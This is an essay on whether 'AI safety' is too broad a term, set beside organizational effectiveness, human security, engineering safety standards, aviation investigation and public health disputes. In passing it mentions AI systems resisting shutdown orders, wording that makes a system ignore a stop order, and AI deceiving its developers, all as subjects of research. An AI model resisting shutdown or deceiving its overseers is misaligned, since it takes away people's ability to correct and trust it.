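Albergotti uses a comparison with the US workplace safety agency to argue that no single agency, organisation or profession can attend to every effect of AI. The people who keep criminals from making biological weapons, in Albergotti's view, probably shouldn't also check whether an image generator reflects ethnic diversity. Albergotti notes that the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. However, an agency with a broad mandate can hire different specialists for each part of it. It becomes overloaded if its staff and budget do not grow with the mandate.

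The objection also has a political side, which depends more on the name itself. In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what the term should cover. One attendee worried that politically uncontroversial work on biological weapons would share a name with content moderation, which is divisive, and that conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". When Google's Gemini model depicted America's founding fathers as Black, advocates feared that the incident would hurt the whole AI safety movement. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction because they wanted to stop that work. The article gives no evidence for that motive.

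Nelson replied that the broad meaning came first and that the British institute tried to narrow it to technical issues with future advanced AI. Nelson told Albergotti that the American approach included young people's mental health, fraud against older consumers and the surveillance of workers, all of which had some support in both parties.

Nelson may be referring to a body of work, and Albergotti to a phrase that many of the people doing that work did not yet use for it. Either way, the history rebuts the charge that activists took over someone else's word, but not the charge that the term covers too much, since it could have done so from the beginning. Nelson's point about the two parties is a better answer to the political worry. A legislator who dislikes debates about diversity may still want to protect pensioners from fraud, so a broad label need not be partisan. Its political prospects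 may depend more on which harms it covers than on how many.

### The decline of "organizational effectiveness"

Other fields have argued over umbrella terms for longer. Hirsch and Levin (1999), in *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police*, traced the rise and fall of organizational effectiveness, an idea once at the forefront of research on organizations. Part of the difficulty with such an idea is that if one hospital treats patients cheaply, a second keeps its nurses for decades and a third saves the most lives, it is not obvious which is the most effective.

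Hirsch and Levin divide the history of the idea into four stages. At first, researchers are excited by a concept that brings many things together. Critics then challenge its validity, which roughly means asking whether it refers to any one thing that a researcher could measure. Scholars try to rescue it by sorting its meanings into types, a stage Hirsch and Levin call "tidying up with typologies". Finally, the concept collapses. They use this case to develop a general model of umbrella concepts.

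AI safety has been through something like the first three stages. Governments founded safety institutes in quick succession, critics such as Albergotti questioned whether the term was becoming too broad, and writers produced typologies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute's four kinds of harm and the three conceptions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish. This resemblance is a poor basis for predicting that the term will collapse, because almost any broad term that people argue about attracts enthusiasts, critics and lists of types.

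A collapse might not harm the research much, either. Hirsch and Levin found that studies of the components of effectiveness continued to thrive after the study of effectiveness declined. Researchers could likewise go on testing hiring programs and shutdown orders if nobody spoke of AI safety any more. But they might lose the money, conference places and access to ministers that come with the label. The hiring team might find these in the AI ethics community, while the shutdown team might have to secure them again under another name. Hirsch and Levin's main case is a concept that declined, so it cannot show how often umbrella terms survive.

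### The survival of "human security"

"Human security" is an umbrella term that survived. The UN Development Programme popularized it in a 1994 report, which proposed that security mean protecting people as well as states. The report listed seven kinds of security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. A person could lack human security because of a civil war, a failed harvest or a polluted river.

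Roland Paris (2001), in *Human Security*, judged the term "human security" "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He argued that it gave little practical guidance to academics who might want to apply it or to policymakers who had to choose between competing goals. Telling a minister who can afford either vaccines or peacekeepers that both serve human security doesn't help the minister choose. Paris still proposed keeping the term as a label for a broad category of research within security studies. "AI safety" could likewise be a heading under which people find each other's work, while funders and regulators set their priorities by some other means.

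Some governments had already narrowed the term "human security" in practice. Canada's official definition mentioned threats to people's "rights, safety and lives", which could cover a great deal. But according to Walter Dorn's overview, *Human Security*, the Canadian government concentrated on physical safety, partly to distinguish human security from human development and partly to focus on problems that seemed to demand international attention. Defenders of the broad version thought the narrow one put too much weight on military intervention. Their opponents replied that the broad version covered too much to be useful in analysis.

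Another answer to critics like Paris was that the term had already worked. In *Body Count*, Owen (2002) observed that many political activists cared little about the lack of a single definition. Human security had been the "coalescing force" behind the convention banning landmines and the International Criminal Court, and they took that as proof enough. This is a serious reply, since both treaties predate Paris's article. But while the broad idea may have brought the campaigners together, the rule they won was narrow and exact, because a treaty on landmines has to define a landmine. The two treaties also can't show whether the campaigns would have succeeded without the term.

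The lack of a definition mattered more to people who wanted to measure progress. Owen (2003), in *Measuring Human Security*, compared six methods and found that each defined human security differently and measured a different combination of threats. The same paradox affected all six, because a definition that includes more harms is harder to measure meaningfully. Owen's own method keeps the UN's broad conception but maps the threats relevant in each region, using subnational data. An AI regulator could similarly keep a broad idea of safety but test hiring software for discrimination and laboratory agents for resistance to shutdown, without trying to score both on one scale.

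Other scholars looked for a compromise between broad and narrow definitions. Owen (2004), in *Human Security*, summarised 21 commentaries on the term and proposed a threshold definition, under which a threat counts if it is severe enough, whatever its cause. The year before, an international commission led by Sadako Ogata and Amartya Sen had defined human security as protection of the "vital core" of human lives. Applied to AI, a threshold would limit what Fearnley and Habli call vertical creep, because a rude chatbot would fall below it, but not horizontal creep, because extinction, mass unemployment and the loss of free elections could all be severe enough. People would also have to agree on where to set the threshold, and the hiring team might suspect that others would set it just above discrimination.

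Human security has not collapsed as organizational effectiveness did, perhaps because it acquired offices and money. Since 2004, a UN unit has administered a trust fund, financed by Japan, for human security projects. In 2012, the UN General Assembly adopted a common understanding of the term that excludes the use or threat of force. This separated it from the doctrine, often associated with it, that other countries may intervene militarily to stop genocide. On Critch's account, clarifying the word should have split its supporters, but governments settled one disputed point and kept the term. They left other points open, and Chinese writers, for example, tend to apply the term to humankind as a whole rather than to each individual. The agreed wording also leaves the fund's managers to decide whether to pay for a clinic or a flood defence, the kind of choice on which Paris found the term unhelpful.

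## What engineering safety fields agree on

Safety engineers in aviation, power generation and chemical manufacturing usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. This definition leaves each industry with the hard choice of which risks to accept, yet these engineers have cooperated for decades across companies and countries.

### A definition that leaves the judgement open

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance separated measuring a risk from judging it. *Public safety* (1976), Harold Davis's editorial about the book in *Physics Today*, explained that scientists and engineers can only estimate the size of a risk. The public or its representatives must then decide whether to accept it. For example, an engineer can work out how often a ladder will collapse, but the people who climb ladders should have a say in whether that is rare enough.

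ISO and IEC, two federations of national standards bodies, keep the same division in their guide for committees that draft safety standards. The first edition defined safety essentially as Fearnley and Habli's baseline does, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51 and confirmed in July 2025, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Harm again covers only health, property and the environment. A tolerable risk is one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

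Committees can also consider cost, the product's purpose and how much safety is achievable, but Guide 51 gives no weights for combining these. IEC notes in its vocabulary for electrical energy storage systems that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". Fearnley and Habli observe that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk and that the criteria vary by industry and application. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, had already made Habli's point that decisions about acceptable risk should consider the technology's benefits and the views of everyone exposed. An insurer and a patients' group can therefore use the same definition and still disagree about whether a particular scanner is safe.

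The committees do share a procedure. They identify the likely users, the intended use and any misuse that a sensible person could foresee. They list the hazards, estimate each risk and reduce it until it is tolerable. They also apply remedies in a fixed order. For example, a company that makes paper shredders should first make the slot too narrow for a child's fingers, then add a guard, and only then rely on a warning, because guards break and people ignore warnings.

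ISO/IEC also advise drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, since the public may take them as a promise that there is no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and would call a floor "slip resistant" rather than "safe". Critch proposes much the same remedy for the word "consciousness".

### Turning the judgement into a number

An inspector can't check a machine against the values of society, so engineers translate those values into a specification. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, does this with safety integrity levels. A level applies to a single safety function, a specific job that a device must do to prevent an accident. For example, a valve might have to open within two seconds when tank pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The level sets how reliably the valve must do this.

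| Safety integrity level | How many times the function must reduce the risk | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10, up to 100 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | More than 100, up to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, gives the example of equipment that would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing prevented it. Reducing this to about one death in 800 years means cutting the risk by a factor of 80, which requires a level 1 safety function. If a regulator decided that people would tolerate only one death in 5,000 years, the function would have to cut the risk by a factor of 500, which requires level 2. Somebody has to decide how many deaths are tolerable before anyone can calculate the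 level required. After that, the designer, the inspector and the insurer can check the same valve without discussing why they want it to work.

The same level number can mean different things in different standards. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Felix Redmill (2000) compared three standards and found that each derived the levels differently. IEC 61508 used the required reduction in risk. A motor industry guideline used how hard a car would be to control if the system failed. A British defence standard used the severity of the accident and, for backup functions, the chance that the first function would fail. An engineer who mentions "level 3" without naming the standard can therefore mislead a colleague from another industry.

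Software adds a further difficulty because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, as metal parts do. Its faults are mistakes in the specification or design. Redmill pointed out that nobody could test complex software for long enough to show that it had met its target. The standards therefore use the level to decide how rigorous the development process must be. *Software SILs*, an article in the SCSC Newsletter, objects that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates.

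Meeting a dependability target also does little good if the system is specified to do the wrong thing. Engineers can agree on how dependable a valve should be and still specify the wrong pressure for it to open at. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% had their primary cause in the specification.

### Why rivals cooperate in aviation

Civil aviation has one of the clearest shared definitions of an accident. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, an accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is seriously damaged or goes missing. It must happen between the time anyone boards the aircraft to fly and the time everyone has got off. A death counts if it follows within 30 days. Investigators in two countries can therefore classify the same event in the same way.

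The annex also makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and rules out assigning blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads, and the countries of its registration, operator, designer and manufacturer can take part. Their interests may conflict, since one may want to protect its airline and another its manufacturer.

Other participants have their own reasons to cooperate. An airline wants to avoid losing aircraft and customers, a pilots' union wants its members to be able to admit mistakes without losing their jobs, and an insurer wants to know how large a risk it is covering. None of them has to adopt another's goal, but they all need the same facts, which they are more likely to get if witnesses don't expect punishment. The protection is incomplete because the annex does not stop prosecutors from opening their own cases.

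Reports of smaller problems work in the same way. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report incidents in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and has no power to take away a pilot's licence. Like the specimens in Berkeley's museum, the reports are also useful for questions that the people who supplied them could not have foreseen. For example, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a generative AI tool that uses the reports to propose possible accidents for experts to review.

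Flying has become much safer. In 2024, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated that passengers worldwide faced a risk of death of one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower. Shared definitions and investigations probably helped, but so did better engines, radar, flight simulators, weather forecasts and devices that warn pilots of high ground. Nobody can measure how much Annex 13 contributed, because we can't observe the same fifty years without it. Flying also remained much more dangerous in some countries than in others, although nearly all had joined the same convention.

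The shared rules also did not prevent a conflict between profit and safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) attributes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, partly to business pressure that led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence, but it worked differently in the new aircraft, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about key differences. The system of investigation helped establish what had gone wrong, but only after Boeing had put other aims ahead of safety.

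### Theories that nobody settled

Safety researchers have also disagreed for decades about why accidents happen. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and in which trouble spreads too fast for anyone to stop it. Nuclear power stations were Perrow's main example.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control to find out why such dangerous work so rarely ended in disaster. They credited constant training, attention to small failures, backup systems and a habit of letting whoever knew most decide in an emergency. Their explanation is called the theory of high-reliability organizations.

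The Berkeley group would see a second cooling pump as protection in case the first one failed, while Perrow would worry that it added another part whose interactions nobody fully understood. In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near-disasters to favour Perrow, but the debate continued.

Operators could train their staff and collect reports of near misses without waiting for an answer. Both theories support this, since a near miss may reveal either an unexpected interaction or a small failure that staff should have caught. But the theories matter when a government decides whether to build something at all. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Likewise, a shared form for reporting AI failures would not settle whether companies should stop building more powerful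 systems.

Researchers later disagreed about what safety means. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, distinguished Safety-I, in which as few things as possible go wrong, from Safety-II, in which as many things as possible go right. People who take the first view mostly study accidents, while those who take the second also study ordinary days, because workers constantly adjust to small problems and usually succeed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected in 2020 that Hollnagel's Safety-I did not describe what safety engineers actually do. Meanwhile, airlines investigated crashes and also sent observers on routine flights. They could combine what they learned because both kinds of study covered the same aircraft and crews.

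### When one door must open and lock

Different aims cause more trouble when they require opposite things from the same object. At a nuclear plant, safety staff want doors that workers can get through quickly in a fire, while security staff want barriers that slow intruders. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers noted in 2010 that such barriers can delay both people escaping and emergency responders.

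After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The European regulator then recommended that two people always be in the cockpit, but in 2016 it let airlines decide whether to require this after assessing the risks.

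People who design doors to protect against fires and people who design them to keep out intruders may share the ultimate goal that nobody dies, but they plan for different events. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to stop hostile people or conditions outside the system from harming it. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) adds that technical standards use different risk models, methods of analysis and kinds of evidence for safety and security. The Chinese word *anquan* in its title covers both safety and security.

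Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, so that the receiver notices accidental errors. An engineer who considered only noise would then judge the message safe, but an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum. The sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against an attacker.

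AI developers face similar conflicts. Lin and colleagues observe that openness about how a system works can help people find its faults but also show attackers its weak points. The shutdown team might want to publish the exact wording that makes a system ignore an order to stop, so that others can check the result, while a security specialist might want to keep it secret. A definition that covers both accidents and attacks would put the two in the same field but wouldn't settle what to publish. They would need a joint review before publication and somebody with the authority to decide, just as a nuclear plant does for decisions about its doors.

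### How much carries over to AI

Several researchers want AI developers to learn from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how people, machines and organisations cause accidents together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that a reliable part is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of a face recognition program that makes no mistakes and so helps an oppressive government find the people it wants to persecute. By contrast, pilots can fly safely with an unreliable weather forecast because they have current measurements and training for sudden changes.

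This method can also deal with harms outside Guide 51's list. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a system that classified people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that if the designers had treated a false accusation as a hazard and traced its effects on a household, they would have seen the need for safeguards, including a proper way to appeal. The hiring team could do the same by treating the rejection of a qualified woman as a hazard and requiring a person to review a sample of rejections. However, it's easier to identify the right hazard after a scandal, and designers must first accept that this kind of harm counts.

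#### Systems with known limits

Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design for particular conditions. Khlaaf points out that they have no test for a generic vehicle that might travel anywhere. An automated car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on a city street in snow, so engineers write down the conditions they designed it for. Khlaaf wants AI developers to do the same and assess the risks of each intended use separately, because otherwise there are too many possible uses to assess.

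This is practical for hiring software, whose developer can say which jobs and countries it is for, but harder for a general chatbot. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler systems are often the better choice where lives are at stake. But companies do sell general systems, and some hazards may be present in every use of a model. For example, a hospital and a bank could each test a model for their own purposes and both miss that it resists shutdown.

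Older methods of analysis also assume stable machines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that they work best when engineers can trace a failure to a broken part and the system doesn't learn or develop new abilities. AI may not meet these conditions. The paper recommends one of Leveson's methods, which looks for dangerous interactions even when every part works as intended.

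#### Losses that people agree to prevent

Everyone in aviation agrees that a crash is a loss, but AI researchers have no agreed list of losses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases for the most advanced AI systems and finds it unclear which dangerous events they should cover. One influential proposal concentrates on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when the expected damage is that large, and who would decide.

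System-safety writers disagree about the list. Khlaaf treats bias in a language model as a hazard and wants assessors to consider race, sex and disability. Kroll and colleagues discuss a medical program that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending to measure illness, but they reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies system safety to the loss of control over AI, and Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case about AI that deceives its developers. All of them draw on the same engineering tradition and share its methods, but they don't agree on whether the shutdown team's problem deserves attention.

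The usual way of calculating risk, multiplying probability by severity, also works poorly for extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a tiny chance of losing everyone can appear infinitely bad. They suggest a British rule that requires companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. But no cost is too high to prevent an infinite loss, so the rule works only if somebody gives extinction a finite weight.

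#### Regulators and accident records

An engineer who builds a safety case for an offshore oil platform can start from detailed legal duties and industry standards. Feakins and colleagues find that developers of advanced AI have no equivalent standards to base their safety requirements on. Companies have set their own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which resemble safety integrity levels. But the companies' levels start from what a model can do, whereas a safety integrity level specifies how often a particular protection may fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars who study nuclear and aviation regulators, and those industries' systems for reporting and investigating incidents, as possible models for AI governance.

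When AI enters an industry that already has accident investigators, the existing arrangements can work well. In May 2016, a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla emphasised that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers but also found that the car's design let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. The board could examine the car, driver and road together because investigating transport accidents was already its job. By contrast, a woman whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may never learn of the error, so there may be no accident to investigate.

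#### Borrowed words

Sharing terms helps only if people use them in the same way. Khlaaf complains that AI developers treat "alignment" as safety, although a system that does what its makers intend can still hurt other people. For example, the makers of an automated car may require it to move into the correct lane before a turn, while a separate safety requirement forbids it from making other drivers brake or swerve sharply. A researcher could reply that a car aligned with human values would already take other drivers into account. Khlaaf answers that even well-intended systems have effects nobody thought of, so somebody still has to look for hazards.

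"Red teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the phrase for trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to stress testing. A customer who knows the older meaning may believe that a company has tested its defences when it has only tested its chatbot. François and colleagues note that people also often confuse "hazard", a source of possible harm, with "risk".

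The term "safety case" has also lost part of its meaning, according to Feakins and colleagues. In older industries, engineers build the argument that a system is safe from the first design until they retire the system. AI developers have tended to argue at the point of release that their tests found no serious problem. An aircraft maker could not justify a new engine that way, because it would have to show how it had made an accident less likely at each stage of the design.

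## What public health shows about a broad aim

Public health is the effort to keep whole populations healthy. People in the field have argued for over a century about whether their work stops at epidemics or extends to poverty, housing and war, whereas everyone in aviation wants to prevent crashes. The history of public health shows how well a field can work when its aim is broad and its members disagree about what it covers.

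### A century of definitions

C.-E. A. Winslow, a professor at Yale, found it hard to answer two students who asked what a career in public health would involve. *The Untilled Fields of Public Health* (Winslow, 1920) defines public health as preventing disease, prolonging life and promoting health "through organized community efforts", a definition people still quote. These efforts include cleaning up the environment, controlling infections, teaching hygiene, organising medical care to catch disease early, and developing "social machinery" that gives everyone a standard of living high enough to stay healthy.

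Winslow argued that practical work had already widened the field. In 1894, Boston sent doctors into schools to find children with contagious diseases. School doctors found that bad teeth and poor eyesight were much more common. Nurses then visited parents to persuade them to have these defects treated. In New York, these visits raised the share treated from 6% to 80%. Some parents couldn't pay, so clinics opened for their children. This widening resembles the horizontal creep that Fearnley and Habli describe in AI safety, but Winslow welcomed it.

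His rule for choosing among so many tasks was to save as many lives as possible with the money available. The broad community that Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine follows nearly the same rule. Health officers, however, could apply it to recorded deaths. In 1916, heart disease killed 114,000 people in the parts of the United States that registered deaths, more than tuberculosis or pneumonia, so an officer who worked only on infections was missing a major cause of death.

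The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), the treaty that founded WHO, defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", not just the absence of disease. The treaty took effect in 1948, and WHO still treats it as the basis for cooperation between countries. Hardly anyone is healthy by this definition, so it is little use to a health minister deciding whom to treat first.

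*The Future of Public Health*, an influential 1988 report by the US Institute of Medicine, defined the field as what society does collectively to make it possible for people to be healthy. The committee visited six states, spoke to more than 350 people and found public health in "disarray", which it blamed partly on a lack of agreement about the field's mission. One state's health department was a major provider of prenatal care for poor women, while in other places women who couldn't pay got none. Some states had moved pollution control to environmental departments, where the health effects of pollution often received less attention.

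This is serious evidence that a field can suffer when its members don't share a mission. But the committee also blamed low salaries, gaps in research and political turnover. State health officers lasted only two years on average. The committee did not compare states that agreed on a mission with states that didn't. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of the Public's Health in the 21st Century* (2003) kept the committee's definition and stressed that it covered the work of businesses and charities as well as governments.

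No definition of public health has become binding. Azari and Borisch (2023), in *What is public health?*, searched for original definitions and found 11, all about 20 years old or older. They also cite a 1999 survey in which over half of 1,234 American voters misunderstood the term. They want an updated definition. Coggon (2025), in *On re-defining public health and making health public*, replies that people keep redefining the field under new names, such as "global health" and "planetary health", and that disagreements about its scope are political. *What isn't public health?* observes that modern definitions are vaguer than Winslow's, so projects with conflicting values can share the label. According to *The core values and principles of public health*, the field has not adopted a single ethical framework either.

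### The quarrel over breadth

In *The Limits of Public Health*, Rothstein (2009) defended a narrow definition he first proposed in 2002. On this view, public health is what officials do under specific legal powers to protect the population. Anyone can run a clinic or teach people to eat well, but only officials can quarantine a traveller or close a restaurant. If "public health" covered every cause of illness, officials might claim such powers over much more of people's lives.

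Rothstein has practical reasons too. Epidemiologists aren't trained to end wars or unemployment. Many agencies already share public health work and struggle to coordinate it, and adding those responsible for education, civil rights and policing would make coordination unmanageable. Quarantine depends on voluntary cooperation, which people may refuse if they see health officials as political. For the same reason, Rothstein opposes tying public health closely to national security, even though both deal with bioterrorism.

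The legal scholar Richard Epstein also wants to limit coercion. *In Defense of the "Old" Public Health* (Epstein, 2004) argues for focusing it on contagious disease and other harms that people impose on each other, such as pollution. Obesity and diabetes affect many people, but Epstein argues that regulating the economy to prevent them is likely to reduce wealth, freedom and eventually health.

*In Support of a Broad Model of Public Health* (Goldberg, 2009) argues that a field cannot do much for health if it leaves the main causes of illness to others. Health improves at each step up the social scale, and studies found this pattern even among British civil servants, who all had access to medical care. A WHO commission reported that Indigenous Australian men lived 17 years less than other Australian men. Goldberg concedes that these are correlations, and that illness can also make people poor.

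Goldberg also fears government power but doubts that a narrow definition of public health would limit it. American states sterilised people without their consent in the twentieth century, when public health practice was closer to the narrow model. A broad definition offers no protection either, since Winslow blamed some poverty on "feeble-minded stock" when he argued for one.

Gostin and Bloche (2003), in *The Politics of Public Health*, accept Epstein's point that some health rules impose hidden costs on poorer people. But they note that chronic illnesses have replaced infections as the main causes of death, and think public health should focus on the largest causes, as it did in the nineteenth century. They also accuse Epstein of presenting moral judgements as economics. He objects to laws that stop insurers from discriminating against people with HIV, because those laws make others pay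 for risky behaviour, yet he would let fast-food companies pass on the costs of fatty meals.

Rothstein and Goldberg both want researchers to study the social causes of illness, and both want somebody to reduce poverty. They disagree about who should do it and with what authority. Rothstein's argument about coercion therefore applies to AI safety only where the label "safety" carries legal power. Researchers don't gain a right to enter a laboratory by calling bias a safety problem. But if a law let inspectors seize any "unsafe" system, its drafters would need to define the word exactly.

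#### What the quarrel changed

It is hard to find a decision that the scholars' dispute changed, but governments do argue about how broad public health's aim should be. In 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and return the agency to its "core mission" of epidemics and outbreaks. A spokesman told Bloomberg Government that the goal was to sharpen the CDC's mission rather than shrink it. HHS still wanted to fight chronic disease, and planned a new agency that PBS reported would largely handle problems not caused by infections.

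*The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (Faust, 2026) reports that the president asked for a 40% cut to the CDC, but Congress gave it $9.2 billion, about 0.15% less than the year before. The layoffs still had lasting effects. *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (ABC News, August 2026) described programmes that had money but no working staff, including the office on smoking, which had $246 million. The scholars probably had little to do with any of this. But officials could use a narrow account of the agency's purpose to justify the cuts, and a broad legal mandate did not keep the smoking office working.

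### Counting the same disease in the same way

Health officers on both sides of the quarrel need to know who is ill and who has died. The Institute of Medicine called collecting and publishing this information a basic duty of every public health agency. The agencies have to count in the same way to combine their figures.

A case definition lists the symptoms and test results required to count someone as a case of a disease. In 1990, the CDC and the state epidemiologists published common definitions for American states, which had been using different criteria. Two health officers could then report the same measles patient in the same way, even if they disagreed about whether public health includes damp housing.

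Even a technical definition can help some people and hurt others. The CDC's early definition of AIDS relied on illnesses that doctors had first seen mainly in gay men. Women with HIV protested that they were dying without being counted as AIDS cases, which could cost them disability benefits. In 1993, the CDC expanded the definition to include invasive cervical cancer, some other conditions, and a very low count of one type of immune cell. Reported cases roughly doubled that year, mainly because of the new definition. An AI incident form that covered only injuries and financial losses could leave out job applicants rejected by an AI system in the same way.

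Governments also share a classification of causes of death. It grew out of a list that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893, and WHO took it over in 1948. Statisticians record the underlying cause, meaning the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. The figures therefore show tuberculosis but not the poverty behind it, and anyone studying poverty has to link deaths to data on income. The classification has also contained moral judgements, such as listing homosexuality as a disorder until WHO approved a revision in 1990.

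Notification rules tell governments when to warn each other. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus or a new type of human influenza. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
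- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A clear rule doesn't guarantee cooperation, and governments sometimes delay because a report can reduce tourism and exports. But governments could agree on the rule without settling whether public health includes housing.

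### Needle exchange and its supporters

People who inject drugs can infect each other with HIV by sharing syringes. Once a test was available, doctors found the virus in more than half of injectors in New York and Edinburgh and a third of those in Amsterdam, according to *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV among Persons*. Needle exchanges supply clean syringes and collect used ones. The Netherlands opened the first in 1984, and Britain and Australia soon had national programmes.

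The United States moved more slowly. *Harm reduction in the USA* recounts that New York's health department proposed a pilot needle exchange in 1985, but the proposal leaked to the police, who effectively vetoed it. The city started a small pilot in 1988, which one opponent called "genocide" against African Americans, and closed it the next year. *The discordance between evidence and health policy in the United States* reports that in 1988 the federal government barred the use of its funds for exchanges until there was proof that they were safe and effective.

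Researchers soon produced evidence that exchanges worked. In Tacoma, Washington, people who used the exchange caught hepatitis B less often than other injectors. In New Haven, Connecticut, researchers tested returned syringes and found signs of HIV in a falling share of them. Opponents replied that there were no randomised trials and that early studies in Montreal and Vancouver had found no benefit. The CDC, quoted in *Effectively engaging faith-based leaders on syringe services programs*, summarises nearly 30 years of research as showing that exchanges help reduce infections and do not increase drug use. Yet the ban lasted, apart from a break between 2009 and 2011, until a Republican Congress lifted most of it in 2015. If the dispute had been only about whether exchanges worked, the evidence would probably have ended it sooner.

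The people who came to support exchanges had different reasons, and often wanted different things from them.

| Supporters | Main reason | What many of them resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Public health doctors | Fewer infections | Rules that made clean syringes hard to get |
| Legislators concerned about cost | Preventing HIV is cheaper than treating it | Public money for the syringes themselves |
| Police | Fewer officers and passers-by pricked by used needles | Giving out needles without collecting old ones |
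| Drug users' groups and civil libertarians | People should be able to protect their lives without fear of arrest | Demands for identification |
| Some clergy | A duty to keep people alive | Anything that seemed to approve of drug use |

Advocates use this variety. *Perspectives of U.S. harm reduction advocates on persuasive message strategies* found that advocates spoke to policymakers about savings and to police about officers' safety. One advocate warned that savings did not persuade policymakers who feared going against their community's values. The supporters had an incompletely theorized agreement about something quite specific, and unlike members of a conflationary alliance, they could all see what they were agreeing to.

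Syringe exchange programmes operated in 39 states and Washington, D.C., by the time of *We're actually more of a likely ally than an unlikely ally*, a study of exchanges and the police. *Two steps forward, one step back* reports that HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell by 70% from 2002 to 2011, and attributes much of the fall to clean syringes. But it estimates that exchanges met only 3% of the need, so other sources of syringes and other changes must have contributed too.

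#### Where the supporters split

The supporters often disagreed about details. Congress still lets exchanges spend federal money on staff and other services, but not on syringes. *Confronting the opioid epidemic* notes that Virginia's law required police support to open an exchange, which gave one partner a veto. In West Virginia, health workers lawfully handed out needles while the state still had laws against drug equipment, a conflict that *Qualitative case study of needle exchange programs in the Central Appalachian region* calls a significant barrier. In 2021, the state began to require users to show identification and set a goal of one returned needle for each new one. Those rules may reassure people worried about litter, but they drive away users who fear arrest.

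Supervised consumption rooms, where people inject drugs while staff stand by to reverse overdoses, caused a deeper split. Supporters who believe that drug users have a right to stay alive can readily accept these rooms, but a legislator who supported exchanges only to save money on HIV treatment has much less reason to.

An emergency can also unite supporters for a time. In 2015, Indiana's governor, Mike Pence, who had opposed needle exchanges, allowed one in rural Scott County after an HIV outbreak among people injecting drugs. New infections fell sharply. In 2021, the county's commissioners voted to close the exchange, some arguing that free needles encouraged drug use. The agreement lasted long enough to help control the outbreak but did not change the commissioners' view of drugs.

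### A common measure of lost health

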